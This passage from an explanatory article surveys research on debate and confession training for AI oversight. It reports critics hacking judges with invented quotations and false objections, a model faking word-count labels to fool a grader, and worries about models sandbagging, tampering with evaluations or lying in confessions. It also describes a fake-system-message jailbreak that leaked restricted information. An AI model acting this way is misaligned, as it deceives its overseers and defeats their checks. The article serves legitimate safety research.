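The Propose-Critique-Decide experiments used easier competition problems and had less clear results. The debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mid-sized open model, and the judge was either the same model or the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B. For each judge, the researchers compared two-turn and four-turn debates with single-player training and RLVR.

The proposer's accuracy on test problems rose in every run. With the weak judge, both kinds of debate scored between single-player training and RLVR, as the researchers had predicted. With the strong judge, the methods scored too closely to rank. That judge could tell correct solutions from incorrect ones almost perfectly at the start, so a critic had nearly nothing to add. This fits the condition under which Elasky and colleagues proposed that debate helps.

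However, the judges got worse during training. In the four-turn debates with the weak judge, agreement between the verdicts and the truth dropped sharply after the first 50 steps. The critic had learned to condemn every solution, and the judge increasingly rejected correct ones. The same thing happened more slowly with the strong judge.

Accuracy could keep rising while the judge got worse because the algorithm compares solutions to the same problem, so correct solutions only need to score higher than incorrect ones. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of correct solutions and 60% of incorrect ones, and later accepts only 40% and 10%. It now rejects most correct solutions, but being correct still raises a solution's expected reward by 0.3. Arcadia Alignment likewise argue that a judge's accuracy doesn't have to improve for the proposer's to rise, as long as the judge's verdicts remain informative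 on average. A judge that rejects too much can therefore be a better source of reward than one that accepts almost everything, provided it still accepts correct solutions more often than incorrect ones.

This is one reason the two groups describe similar protocols so differently. Debate reduced reward hacking and slightly raised accuracy in the DeepMind runs. Accuracy also rose in the Propose-Critique-Decide runs, but reward hacking got worse because the critic was hacking the reward. Kenton and colleagues attribute much of the difference to the data. The Qwen model could already solve most of the problems it was given, and they think this is why the other group limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens. Some of the rise in accuracy may have come from learning to solve problems within that limit, which would also explain why accuracy rose under every method.

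The weak-judge ranking is tentative for two other reasons. It comes from a single random seed, and the researchers say they put more effort into refining the prompts for debate than for single-player training.

### Does the critic need training?

An untrained critic did not help in DeepMind's preliminary runs, but it provided most of the benefit in Arcadia Alignment's best-of-N experiments. Arcadia tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 28 programming problems, visual puzzles and formal proofs in the language Lean, choosing problems the model solved between 5% and 60% of the time. The main judge was a smaller Qwen model that answered only "yes" or "no".

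Selecting the proposer's best-scoring solution without a critic raised accuracy by about 20 points on the puzzles. On the programming problems, accuracy fell while the judge's approval rose, so even this limited selection was enough for judge hacking. Adding a critic reduced the hacking on the programming problems and the proofs. Adding a rebuttal then raised accuracy further on the programming problems and puzzles but lowered it on the proofs.

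Debate also adds text, so part of the benefit could have come from extra computation. To test this, the researchers gave the proposer as many additional thinking tokens as the longest critique and rebuttal had used. Debate still did better on programming and puzzles, but extra thinking did better on the proofs. Letting the judge reason before answering improved accuracy when there was no critic, but otherwise changed little.

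Choosing the most damaging of ten critiques made almost no difference on average, but it did help on five of the ten programming problems, where the stronger critiques more often included a numerical counterexample. One proposer guessed the formula N × M × (N × M + N − 1) for the average number of random steps needed to visit every point of a star-shaped network with N arms of length M. The formula gives 6 for two arms of length 1. The judge gave the solution a 59% chance of being right after reading a weak critique whose calculation also gave 6, but a zero chance after reading a strong critique that put the correct value at 4.

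Arcadia Alignment count the strong critique as a successful counterexample. It correctly concludes that the formula is wrong, but its own arithmetic is also wrong. The correct value is 5, because it takes one step to reach the first end and four more, on average, to reach the other. Selecting critiques for the damage they do favours confident counterexamples whether or not they are true, which may be part of why it adds so little. A false counterexample to a correct solution could be just as persuasive.

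An analysis posted in response to the study suggests another reason. Extra critiques can help by allowing the judge's scores to be averaged over many critiques or by allowing the strongest critique to be picked. Averaging had a large effect, while picking the strongest had very little, except on programming problems with a rebuttal. In the DeepMind training, each solution faces only one critique, so its reward is much noisier than an average over many. This could partly explain why an untrained critic looks good in one setting and useless in the other.

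Best-of-N selection also puts less pressure on the proposer than reinforcement learning does. Arcadia Alignment acknowledge that training the critic might matter only on harder problems or under heavier optimisation than they used.

A related method supports training the critic when its claims are easy to check. *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a critic to name one specific, probable flaw in an output, such as a false statement in a biography or an input that breaks a program. An external check then determines whether the flaw is real, by comparing the statement with Wikipedia or running the program, so the critic can't win by sounding convincing. If the flaw is real, the critic gets 1 and the generator 0, and otherwise the rewards are reversed.

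Under this rule, trained critics did better than fixed ones. For eight-sentence biographies, the method raised the share of correct facts from 65.3% to 88.9%. Checking every fact reached 86.7% and needed 5.7 times as many checks, while training on the scores of a separate reward model reached only 72.3%. The difference from the Arcadia result makes sense if training a critic makes it better at whatever wins, because a critic can win only by finding real flaws when there is an external check, but puts some of its extra skill into persuasion when the judge can be persuaded.

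### How far the results reach

The DeepMind comparison is the best evidence that debate training can improve a model's answers, but part of the difference may come from the training settings. The proposer changed more slowly at each step in debate because of the lower learning rate and the shared batches, and slower learning could delay reward hacking with or without a critic. The three single-player runs differed only in their random seeds, so they can't separate the effect of the critic from the effect of slower learning.

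Slower learning probably doesn't fully explain the difference between debate and the baseline. If debate were only learning more slowly, its accuracy should have peaked and then declined, as the baseline's did, but it levelled off well before the end of training. Debate also reached a higher peak, though a lower learning rate alone can sometimes have that effect. A single-player run at the lower rate would be an easy way to test whether the rate accounts for the difference.

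Three of the four debate runs used different limits on the length of critiques, and the fourth used a different prompt. Their similar results make it reasonable to pool them and suggest that the benefit doesn't depend on one exact setting. The benefit does depend on having some limit, because in preliminary runs without one, Kenton and colleagues saw accuracy collapse as the critic learned to hack the judge. They obtained the published gain after finding rules that kept the game balanced, and they found those rules on problems where they could measure accuracy.

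The measure of success was also narrow, because a solution counted as correct if its final answer was right, even if the reasoning was poor. RLVR has the same weakness, so the comparison is fair, but a developer would usually care about the reasoning too.

The judge and policy were both Gemini models with similar designs and training. A person judging a far more capable system might fall for different tricks, or might be harder to fool with the ones that worked here. The set-up is closer to the future that Kenton and colleagues expect, in which older models judge newer ones.

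Mathematics probably suits debate, because an objection to a proof can be short and decisive. Whether code is maintainable or a research plan is sensible may depend on many considerations, and a persuasive critic might be much harder to tell from a correct one. For such tasks, Kenton and colleagues suggest training with small models and using a stronger judge, kept out of training, in place of an answer key. Zhou's results suggest this plan is risky. Wrong answers that had evolved to satisfy one judge also fooled larger models and models from other families, and a panel that required three model families to agree still accepted 55% of them.

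## What goes wrong when debaters learn against each other?

Under RLVR, the answer 704 to the letters problem earns the same reward at every stage of training. In debate, the reward for a solution also depends on the model's current critiques, which change during training. A solution that skips two steps might win early, when critics overlook gaps, and lose later, even with the same judge. Each role has to learn the best reply to an opponent that is also learning.

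### Progress, cycling and standing still

If the proposer wins 60% of debates throughout training, both roles may be improving at the same speed, both may have stopped learning, or they may be cycling through the same strategies. Suppose the proposer skips steps, so the critic learns to attack the gaps. The proposer responds by spelling out every step, and the critic switches to complaining about the wording. The proposer then shortens its solutions, and the old attack works again. Each change wins debates for a while, but neither role gets better at mathematics.

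Researchers can tell these cases apart by saving copies of the model during training, called checkpoints, and having the proposer from one checkpoint debate the critic from another. The table gives invented win rates for the proposer.

| Case | Critic's checkpoint | Early proposer | Middle proposer | Late proposer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both improving | Early | 60% | 75% | 85% |
| | Middle | 45% | 60% | 75% |
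| | Late | 30% | 45% | 60% |
| Cycling | Early | 60% | 80% | 40% |
| | Middle | 40% | 60% | 80% |
| | Late | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| Both standing still | Early | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| | Middle | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| | Late | 60% | 60% | 60% |

A proposer facing the critic from its own checkpoint wins 60% of debates in every case. When both roles are improving, the proposer's win rate rises from left to right and falls from top to bottom. When they are cycling, the late proposer wins 80% against the middle critic but only 40% against the early one, because it no longer guards against the early critic's style of attack. The difference appears only when early and late checkpoints debate each other, because in both cases a proposer does well against the critic from the checkpoint just before its own.

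Real matrices are less orderly and contain sampling error. In *ShuttleArena* (2026), a study of self-play in simulated badminton, later players usually beat earlier ones, but not in a perfect order. The study used 200 rallies for each entry, which leaves an uncertainty of about 7 percentage points either way when the win rate is near 50%. Reducing that to 2 points would take about 2,400 rallies per entry.

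Kenton and colleagues applied this test to a debate run with a 100-word limit on critiques. They matched each checkpoint with itself and with opponents from 5% earlier and 5% later in training. Against a fixed critic, later proposers won more often until about 40% of the way through training, when accuracy also levelled off. Against a fixed proposer, later critics did better for roughly the first 25%. After those points, neither role improved consistently, and they saw no clear cycling.

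These win rates come only from matches between nearby checkpoints, so they can't rule out a slow cycle during the first 40% of training. Real progress is the more likely explanation, since accuracy on test problems rose over the same period. A slow cycle later in training should have produced continued gains against nearby checkpoints, but these didn't appear. A cycle shorter than 5% of training could still look like noise.

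Training against a mixture of past opponents can discourage cycling, because a player must still be able to beat old strategies. In *ShuttleArena*, players that faced a wider range of past opponents generally kept improving for longer than players that faced only recent ones, although individual runs varied. Kenton and colleagues used only the current model as the opponent. A mixture would require storing and running old checkpoints, and would use part of training on opponents the model can already beat.

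### Why critics learn to mislead the judge

The critic earns 1 − r whether the proposer's answer is right or wrong. Suppose 73 of 100 answers are correct, and the judge accepts 66 of the correct ones and 9 of the wrong ones. The critic wins the other 25 debates. If it reported only real errors and the judge always accepted its reports, it would win 27, only two more. Persuading the judge to reject correct answers could gain it up to 66 more. The incentive to mislead also grows as the proposer improves. If 90 of the 100 answers were correct, the same honest critic would win only 10 debates.

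These totals don't account for how hard each kind of win is to get. Debate rests on the hope that false objections are harder to defend than true ones, which would prevent most of those 66 wins. But Kenton and colleagues found that a critic was slow to learn how to convince their judge of the truth, and they think it is considerably easier to learn to exploit the judge's blind spots.

Telling the critic to be honest didn't help. The default prompt in the DeepMind experiments called the critic an "Honest Broker" and told it to confirm correct solutions. An alternative prompt asked for the strongest evidence against the solution. Training led to the same behaviour with both prompts. The critic often conceded at first but rarely did later. It learned to point out steps that the proposer had skipped, which the judge found convincing. It also learned to quibble about wording, such as whether the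 numbers in a problem were real or complex, which won some votes but rarely a majority.

The standard judge could resist some bluffs. One problem asked for which x the terms log₂ x, 1 + log₄ x and log₈ 4x form a geometric sequence. With y = log₂ x, this becomes y² − 4y − 12 = 0, so y is 6 or −2, and x is 64 or 1/4. The proposer got this right and also ruled out x = 1, which makes the first term zero. The critic claimed there was an "outcome-changing error" in how the proposer handled x = 1. The judge checked that x = 1 gives 0, 1 and 2/3, which isn't a geometric sequence, and ruled for the proposer. The critic easily swayed the weakened judge, routinely making up quotations from the solution or falsely claiming that the proposer had misread the question.

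Critics also dominated when the rules restricted them less. In early DeepMind runs without a word limit, critiques became much longer and the critic soon won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long arguments. In the Propose-Critique-Decide experiments, the critic learned to attack every solution in harsh, emotional language, whether or not it had found an error. In the four-turn version, it often began by agreeing with the proposer, then called the solution incorrect in its final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. The researchers blamed this on the critic having the last word and no incentive to be honest. Kenton and colleagues think debate training probably leads to judge hacking unless the rules restrict the players.

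### How answers can improve while verdicts get worse

A critic that makes the judge harsher doesn't always harm the proposer. In the Propose-Critique-Decide runs, the proposer's accuracy kept rising. The effect on the proposer depends on how much more often the judge accepts correct solutions than wrong ones. The table uses invented figures, with 73% of solutions correct, to show how far judge hacking can go before that difference disappears.

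| Stage | Correct solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Difference | Judge's accuracy | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced debate | 90% | 60% | 30 points | 76.5% | 0.35 |
| Critic hacks the judge | 40% | 10% | 30 points | 53.5% | 0.29 |
| Critic wins almost everything | 3% | 1% | 2 points | 28.9% | 0.06 |

Between the first two stages, the judge's accuracy falls by 23 points, but its MCC, the measure that Kenton and colleagues tracked, falls much less. If g is the difference in acceptance, p the share of solutions that are correct and q the share the judge accepts, then

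MCC = g × √(p(1 − p) / (q(1 − q)))

MCC depends directly on the difference that the proposer learns from, whereas the judge's accuracy can fall sharply while that difference stays the same. In the last stage, almost every solution loses, whether or not it is correct, so the proposer has little left to learn from. The critic won on almost every problem in the early DeepMind runs without a word limit, so those runs may have been close to this stage.

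A developer without an answer key would see only that the proposer's reward is falling. This happens both when the critic finds more real errors and when it gets better at making up errors, so the developer can't tell from the reward alone whether the critic is hacking the debate.

### Rules that keep the game balanced

The evidence is strongest for word limits. Kenton and colleagues found that limits of 50, 100 and 150 words all kept the game stable, though at 150 words the critic became more aggressive, used bold text and occasionally dominated.

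Some serious objections fit within a short word limit. In one problem, the proposer worked out that a certain sum had to be at least about 3.62, then assumed it could equal that value. Within 100 words, the critic pointed out that at this value a cubic equation that needed three positive roots had only one real root. The judge confirmed this and rejected the answer. But a subtler error may take more words to explain than the limit allows, and then the judge may miss it. Kenton and colleagues want rules that stop judge hacking without keeping critics from explaining such errors.

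Giving the proposer a rebuttal takes the last word away from the critic. In one debate with the weakened judge, the proposer correctly solved a problem using calculus, and the critic vaguely urged the judge to look closely at a derivative. The proposer explained in its rebuttal why the derivative was right, and the judge accepted the answer. The judge might have accepted it without the rebuttal, but rebuttals did help the weakened judge overall.

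Rebuttals had mixed results with untrained debaters, but Elasky and colleagues caution in *When does debate help a weak judge?* that they might still be useful in training. The extra turn also gives the proposer practice in bluster, and longer debates may have another drawback. Brown, Kirch and colleagues found that longer debates and weaker judges slowed the correction of faults that earlier training had put into a model.

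Simultaneous final statements would stop the critic from agreeing at first and then attacking when no reply is possible. But false claims in those statements would go unanswered, as in the debates that Arnesen and colleagues ran. A judge could ignore claims that first appear there, but would then miss a real error that the critic noticed late.

Another proposal is to penalise the critic when the proposer can show that a critique is unfounded. Suppose bluffing about a correct solution raises the critic's average reward from 0.1 to 0.3, and the judge recognises half of all bluffs. The penalty must then exceed 0.4 to remove the incentive to bluff, since 0.3 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.1. If the judge also mistakes a fifth of true objections for bluffs, a penalty of 0.4 makes honest critics lose an average of 0.08 per true objection. If the critic learns to bluff so well that the judge recognises only a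 tenth of bluffs, the penalty must exceed 2. The penalty needed depends on how well the judge recognises bluffs, and training makes them harder to recognise. The method would be more reliable where a program can check the critic's claim.

Developers could also make the judge harder to fool by having it commit to its own answer before giving a verdict. When Zhou tried this on grade-school problems, the judge accepted 1.2% of wrong answers, compared with 71.9% when the prompt only asked it to recompute the answer. When Zhou used this kind of verdict as the training reward, the judge accepted no wrong answers throughout training. Committing first might also help a judge resist false critiques, but Zhou's experiments had no critic. The method works only if the judge can solve the problem. A judge that can't will reject correct answers that differ from its own, and debate is meant for problems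 beyond the judge's ability.

Another option is to stop training early. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) describes a game in which one role sets programming problems and another solves them. The problem-setter has a dominant strategy that harms the solver, so the paper recommends stopping before the model fully discovers it. In debate, training would have to stop before the critic learns to hack the judge, and that point is hard to identify without known answers.

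### Two roles in one network

When the critic and the solution writer share weights, training one role can affect the other. Rewarding the critic for calling steps unjustified might make the model more careful when it writes solutions, or it might make the model doubt correct steps. Kenton and colleagues list interference between the roles as a possible drawback but didn't measure it.

In *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?*, Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2026) found a more mechanical kind of interference in models trained to cooperate. Their algorithm averaged the training signal over the tokens in each output, so a token in a 100-token output counted 20 times as much as one in a 2,000-token output. Roles with short outputs, such as the one that combined other copies' answers, had an outsized influence on the shared weights, and the roles that solved the problems learned slowly.

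The alternative was to give each kind of role its own adapter, a small set of trainable weights added to a frozen model. In one arrangement, three copies of a 1.7-billion-parameter model solved a mathematics problem and a fourth call combined their answers. Accuracy peaked at 50.9% with separate adapters and 46.5% with a shared one, though each figure comes from a single run. When Zeng and colleagues corrected the weighting, the shared adapter learned as fast as separate ones and peaked as high, but its accuracy also declined after the peak, as theirs did.

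Debate could have the same problem, because critiques are much shorter than solutions. The effect may be smaller if the critic also writes a long private reasoning section, since training applies to that text too. Kenton and colleagues haven't published how their algorithm weights tokens. Researchers could use adapters to test whether separate roles help in debate, which would take far less memory than using a second full network.

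### Training prover-estimator debate

Prover-estimator debate has stronger theoretical guarantees than the basic protocol, but those guarantees depend on the critic adapting to the current proposer. In *When Debate Fails*, an AAAI symposium paper, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train both roles and got almost no learning.

The debates used questions about long stories from QuALITY. The proposer claimed that an answer was right and split the claim into subclaims. The critic gave each subclaim a probability, and the proposer chose one to split further. At the end, GPT-5-mini or Gemini Flash 2.0 replaced human judgement. Both debaters started as copies of a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, and each had its own weights.

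Guan and Hou trained the critic with a penalty called the Brier score, (y − p)², where p is the probability the critic gives that a subclaim is true, and y is 1 if the subclaim is true and 0 if it is false. A critic that always answers 0.5 gets a penalty of 0.25 on every subclaim. They updated the critic at every iteration. Every fifth iteration, they also updated the proposer by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for exposing the critic's errors and for reaching correct answers.

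The critic's accuracy stayed around 60% without a clear upward trend. The proposer's average reward stayed mostly negative, and the model changed very little from its starting point. Versions with 3 and 8 billion parameters did no better. In one transcript from the 3-billion-parameter model, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support, and the critic's probabilities stayed near 0.5 even though it could read the story.

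Guan and Hou conclude that training may not be able to reach an equilibrium that is good in theory, and they regard the failure as structural rather than a matter of scale. Their evidence doesn't establish that it is structural. With at most 100 iterations and an update every five, the smallest proposer got only about 20 rounds of updates, and a penalty for moving away from the original model limited its changes further. Because the proposer hardly changed, the experiment can't show where longer training would have led. The theory also assumes that the critic has much more computing power than the proposer, but in the experiment the two models were the same size.

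The experiment shows that the incentives matter only once the proposer writes subclaims that bear on the main claim, the critic estimates probabilities better than chance, and the final judgements are reliable. These models failed at the first two, and the final judgements were noisy. Guan and Hou suggest checking each part separately, training the critic until its probabilities are accurate, and only then training the two roles together, with slower updates for the proposer. They did not get far enough to test whether the protocol stops obfuscated arguments.

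### What sets the pace of judge hacking

The DeepMind policy hacked a weakened judge sooner than the standard one. This might be because the weakened judge was worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, or because the gap in ability between judge and policy was larger. Weakening the judge changes both, so this comparison can't separate the two explanations. The distinction matters because policies will keep improving. If the gap is the cause, a judge that is safe today will become easier to hack as the policy gets stronger, even if the judge gets no worse.

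Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tried to separate the two explanations with 12 pairings of small policies and frozen judges, without any critics. The policies were Qwen models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters working on grade-school mathematics. Wang measured a judge's skill by its AUC, the chance that it scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one, and defined the gap as

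gap = logit(judge's AUC) − logit(policy's accuracy)

where logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x)). For a judge with an AUC of 0.844 and a policy that is 33% accurate, the gap is 1.69 − (−0.71) = 2.40. A larger gap means a judge that is stronger relative to the policy.

The measure of hacking was the fooled fraction, h = (F − F₀) / (1 − F₀), where F is the share of wrong answers the judge accepts and F₀ is that share before training. h is 0 before training and reaches 1 if the judge accepts every wrong answer. Before the relevant runs, Wang chose two comparisons in which the judge with the larger gap was worse.

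| Comparison | Policy | Judge | Judge's AUC | Gap | Steps until h reached 0.5 | h in steps 101–150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5B | Qwen 3B | 0.844 | 2.40 | 26 | 0.82 |
| | 1.5B | Qwen 7B | 0.873 | 1.49 | 90 | 0.41 |
| Second | 0.5B | Qwen 1.5B | 0.740 | 1.76 | 19 | 0.98 |
| | 1.5B | Qwen 3B | 0.808 | 0.99 | 37 | 0.65 |

In both comparisons, the judge with the larger gap was fooled sooner and more completely. If the gap determined how quickly judges were fooled, that judge should have taken at least as long to be fooled as the other. Across all 12 pairings, better judges had a lower final fooled fraction, with a rank correlation of −0.69 between AUC and that fraction. The result for speed is less certain, because 12 pairings are too few to separate the effect of the judge's skill from that of the gap.

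These policies learned to fool their judges with ordinary-looking mistakes. In one problem, Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter 8 and Quincy 28. The policy gave the total as 31 instead of 41, and the 7-billion-parameter judge accepted the answer. Training on a judge's reward never raised average accuracy on new problems by more than 4 points, while training the larger policy on the correct answers raised it by 5.4.

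Wang found that a judge's size was a poor guide to its fooled fraction across model families. Judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters ended with fooled fractions of 0.37 (Qwen), 0.67 (Llama) and 0.85 (OLMo). Wang limits the finding about AUC to general-purpose judges, because policies can still hack more accurate judges of mathematics, especially fine-tuned ones.

The results also provide little evidence about judges much weaker than the policy, the case that concerns scalable oversight. Only one of Wang's judges was smaller than its policy, and it solved the problems about as well as the policy did. The judges also answered in one word, without reasoning. In debate, how well a judge separates right answers from wrong ones depends partly on the critic, which changes during training, so testing the judge at the start of training would be less informative than it was here.

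## How does confession training work?

Confession training also relies on a judge that a model could learn to fool. OpenAI theorizes that when an answer breaks the rules, admitting it is easier than inventing a story the judge will believe.

### A letter and its confession

In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for a letter from a famous chef who is trying a new sport, with sentences that alternate between 12 and 18 words. The model writes in its private reasoning that exact counts are hard to guarantee and that it should approximate. It then writes a letter about tennis and puts a number after each sentence, (12), (18), (12), as if it had counted the words. The first three sentences of the published English version have 11, 19 and 20 words, but OpenAI translated at least part of the example, so the original counts may differ.

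The labels are a reward hack. OpenAI had deliberately chosen a weak judge that was bad at counting words, and during training the model found that false labels could persuade it. After the answer, the episode continues:

1. A system message tells the model to write a confession report about its last answer.
2. The model lists the instructions, constraints and objectives that the answer should have satisfied, including unstated ones.
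3. It goes through the list and explains whether the answer satisfied each item.
4. It lists any uncertainties, ambiguities or difficult judgement calls.
5. The confession grader scores the report on how complete the list is, how accurate the compliance analysis is and how well the report covers the uncertainties.

One objective for the chef's letter was to describe the sport and the chef's first impression of it. The confession marks this as met and quotes the line about tennis. It marks the requirement to alternate sentence lengths as failed, because the first sentence is labeled as having 12 words but doesn't seem to. Under uncertainties, the model could have listed whether the greeting counted as a sentence.

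This confession admits the failure but is less clear about the labels, which it mentions as part of an attempt to get the counts right without adding that they could mislead a reader. In an online discussion of their post, Barak, Wu and colleagues agreed that confessions are currently better at revealing what a model did than why. To find out why, researchers generally have to rerun the task without the suspected motive and see whether the behaviour changes.

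The request for a confession comes in a system message because users shouldn't be able to trigger one. A participant in the same discussion had used a fake system message in a competition for breaking models' safeguards. It told the model to put restricted information in a separate field, supposedly hidden from the user, and it worked on more than 20 models. Barak and colleagues replied that developers would have to train models to ignore fake requests before deploying confessions. They added that a model usually only has to confess that it refused something and why, without including the restricted information.

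### Grading without an answer key

The grader sees the request, the answer, the system message and the confession, but not the private reasoning behind the answer. Barak and colleagues say showing the grader this reasoning didn't help much. They also want confessions to remain useful if future models reason in a form people can't read.

The grader has no label showing whether the letter actually met the word counts. OpenAI points out that if developers had such labels, they could penalise the violation directly and wouldn't need a confession. The grader therefore rewards confessions it judges honest and complete, and it can be wrong.

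Some other methods of training self-reports can check them against a known answer. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) describes adding an "observer" role to a model, which answers questions about how the same model behaves as an assistant. For example, the observer might estimate how likely the assistant is to change its answer if the user's prompt changes in a particular way. The researchers then sample the assistant's responses to the changed prompt and reward the observer for giving a probability close to how often the answer actually changed, so a false report earns nothing extra for being persuasive. This works only for questions that the assistant's behaviour can settle, and many instructions in ordinary requests can't be checked this way.

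The observer experiment also bears on how much a confessing model benefits from any information it has about its answer that an outside reader lacks, a question Barak and colleagues left open. On tests of detecting behaviour such as flattery and reward hacking, the observer's average AUC, the measure Wang used for judges, was 0.907. Two larger models trained on the same data, but without the assistant's weights, reached 0.684 and 0.647. The best outside reader, a more capable model that read the transcripts without this training, reached 0.828.

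### Keeping the two rewards apart

Let x be the user's request, z the model's private reasoning, y its answer, s the system message and c the confession. The two rewards are

answer's reward = R₁(x, y)

confession's reward = R₂(x, y, s, c)

The confession c doesn't appear in R₁. Once the model has written the letter, its reward for the letter is the same whatever it confesses. OpenAI's posts don't give the training algorithm, but in the policy-gradient form used earlier for debate, the update would be

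change in θ = η × [A₁ × ∇ log π(z, y | x) + A₂ × ∇ log π(c | x, z, y, s)]

A₁ and A₂ are the advantages calculated from R₁ and R₂, respectively. The first term reinforces a successful letter even if its labels are false.

The model keeps the reward for a letter it has admitted faking, because taking back too much of it would teach the model to lie in its confessions. Suppose the letter received a reward of 1, and an honest confession receives 0.9 on average and a false one 0.5. Without a deduction, the total is 1.9 for honesty and 1.5 for lying. If the developer deducts 0.6 for an admission, the total for honesty falls to 1.3, and training on the total would teach the model to lie. With these numbers, any deduction above 0.4 has that effect.

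The developer could subtract the 0.6 only when updating the letter, so that the confession itself carried no penalty. Training would then favour letters that the model is less likely to confess to. Some of these would have the right word counts, but others would contain cheats that the model doesn't recognise or can explain away. Adding a bonus to the answer for a good confession would instead encourage blatant cheating, because it is often the easiest kind to document. Under OpenAI's rule, a confession can neither raise nor lower the answer's reward.

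Confession training rewards the confession and the main answer separately, but both rewards update the same weights. *Split Personality Training* (2026) notes that training confessions could therefore make a model worse at its main task. Its method puts the honest role in an adapter that is switched off while the model writes its main answer, so honesty training can't change that answer. Confession training lacks this protection, but any honesty it teaches might also spread to the main answer.

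### Why honesty might be the easiest way to earn the reward

The confession grader can make mistakes, so the model might learn to fool it too. Barak and colleagues accept this, but argue that honest confessions will usually earn more reward than dishonest ones, even with a flawed grader.

Suppose the model has cheated. Let h be the probability that a false confession passes and q the probability that the grader accepts an honest one. If acceptance earns 1 and rejection 0, lying earns h on average and honesty earns q. Training favours honesty when

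q > h

Barak and colleagues give the example of a difficult programming task. The model has a 10% chance of writing a solution that passes the tests and a 50% chance of getting a hack past the reward model, so training on the answer's reward favours the hack. The model then has to confess. Even if a false confession also has a 50% chance of fooling the confession grader (h = 0.5), an honest one has a higher expected reward as long as the grader accepts it more than half the time. An honest confession should easily meet that threshold when the model can show exactly how it rigged the test.

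The 10% chance of solving the task no longer matters. At 1% or 40%, the model would still do better by hacking, and the comparison between q and h would be the same. Above 50%, the model would do better by solving the task and would have no hack to confess.

The table varies h and q. The first row uses the authors' h with an invented q, and the others are invented too.

| Situation | False confession passes (h) | Honest confession accepted (q) | What earns more |
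|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious hack, grader easily fooled | 0.50 | 0.90 | Honesty, by 0.40 |
| Obvious hack, grader accepts most denials | 0.85 | 0.90 | Honesty, by 0.05 |
| Complicated hack that the grader half understands | 0.50 | 0.45 | Lying, by 0.05 |
| Complicated hack, grader accepts most denials | 0.85 | 0.45 | Lying, by 0.40 |

A grader that misses 85% of lies can still reward honesty if it nearly always understands an admission, but a grader that catches more lies can end up rewarding lying when the truth is hard to explain.

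The chef's letter shows why q might usually be higher. The grader would have to count the words in every sentence to confirm that the letter complied, but only the 11 words in the first sentence to confirm an admission that it didn't. In the experiment that produced the letter, the same weak model graded both answers and confessions, and confessions became more accurate even as the model being trained learned to write answers that fooled the grader.

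The argument is strongest for deliberate cheating, because a model that knows what it did can point to the evidence. OpenAI found that most missed confessions came from confusion instead.

In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) tested a similar inequality in experiments without confessions. In one, a model had to say whether a Python function was correct or buggy. If it answered "buggy", it had to give an input that made the function fail, which a program could check. A valid input earned r. The answer "correct" always earned b, whether or not it was true. If the model finds a valid input with probability p, the honest answer about a buggy function has the higher expected reward when pr > b. This is the confession rule with pr in place of q and b in place of h.

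Across seven combinations of model and task, no run that started with pr above b ended with collapsed honesty, which Bottman and Oblomkov define as honesty of 20% or less. Most runs that started with pr well below b did collapse. When pr started just below b, the model sometimes recovered by getting better at its honest answers. On one set of logic problems with pr/b = 0.95, honesty fell in all four runs and then rose again to between 68% and 85%. When the researchers instead rewarded honest answers at random, with a probability equal to the model's initial success rate, every run collapsed because getting better at those answers did not increase the reward.

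This supports the claim that a model adopts whichever kind of report is rewarded more. It's less reassuring about what happens as training continues, because a model may learn both to present its admissions more clearly, which raises q, and to write more convincing denials, which raises h. In Bottman and Oblomkov's experiments, the reward for bluffing was fixed, so only the reward for honest reports could increase.

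The results also suggest that the order of training matters. On harder logic problems, models trained from the start at a ratio of 0.92 fell to 4–15% honesty and were at most 47% honest after 160 steps. Models trained first at a more generous ratio and then at 0.92 stayed at least 67% honest. A developer might similarly begin confession training with cheats that are easy to prove, so that the model already tends to admit cheating when it reaches cheats that are harder to prove.

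### When the grader can't check a denial

Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher, thinks the argument probably holds today but won't hold for much more capable models. Roger raised this objection on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers discuss their work, in response to the January post by Barak and colleagues.

The problem case is an AI that does something wrong that people would find hard to notice, such as tampering with the measurements used to evaluate it or deliberately performing badly. When it has to confess, it reports what a person would say based only on the obvious signs. It might do this as part of a plan to deceive, or just because training taught it to imitate human judgements.

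Suppose a model rigs an experiment in a long research report, then claims in its confession that everything went well. To detect this, the grader would have to find the flaw in the experiment, which is as hard as judging the report in the first place. The same is true if the model admits to a formatting error but claims that nothing worse happened. In these cases, h could be close to 1.

Roger's objection comes from an older problem, eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which is how to get an AI to report what it knows when people can't check the report. The essay *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* explains why rewards from a fallible person can teach the wrong rule. Suppose a grader is wrong about 5 confessions in 100. A model that always tells the truth gets rewarded for 95 of them, but one that always writes what the grader believes gets rewarded for all 100.

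One participant in the discussion doubted that a few wrong rewards would matter so much. They argued that training mostly strengthens tendencies a language model already has, so a tendency to report honestly could prevail as long as the grader usually rewards it. Another replied that this argument holds for random grading errors but not for systematic ones, which always push the model towards saying what the grader believes.

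Barak and colleagues replied that a model would have to be extremely good at predicting which lies the grader will accept. If it isn't, admitting the problem is safer, because the model can supply evidence and the grader will very probably believe it. They also suggested giving the grader more computing time than the model has.

Whether a model earns more by lying can depend on how well it predicts which lies will pass. Suppose false confessions would pass in 60 of 100 cases and honest ones are accepted 90% of the time. A model that can't tell the cases apart earns 0.6 on average by lying and 0.9 by being honest, so it should always be honest. A model that knows exactly which 60 lies will pass can lie in those cases and be honest in the other 40, which raises its average to 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.96. If the model could only sort the cases into 50 where lies pass 80% of the time and 50 where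 they pass 40% of the time, honesty would still earn a higher reward in both groups.

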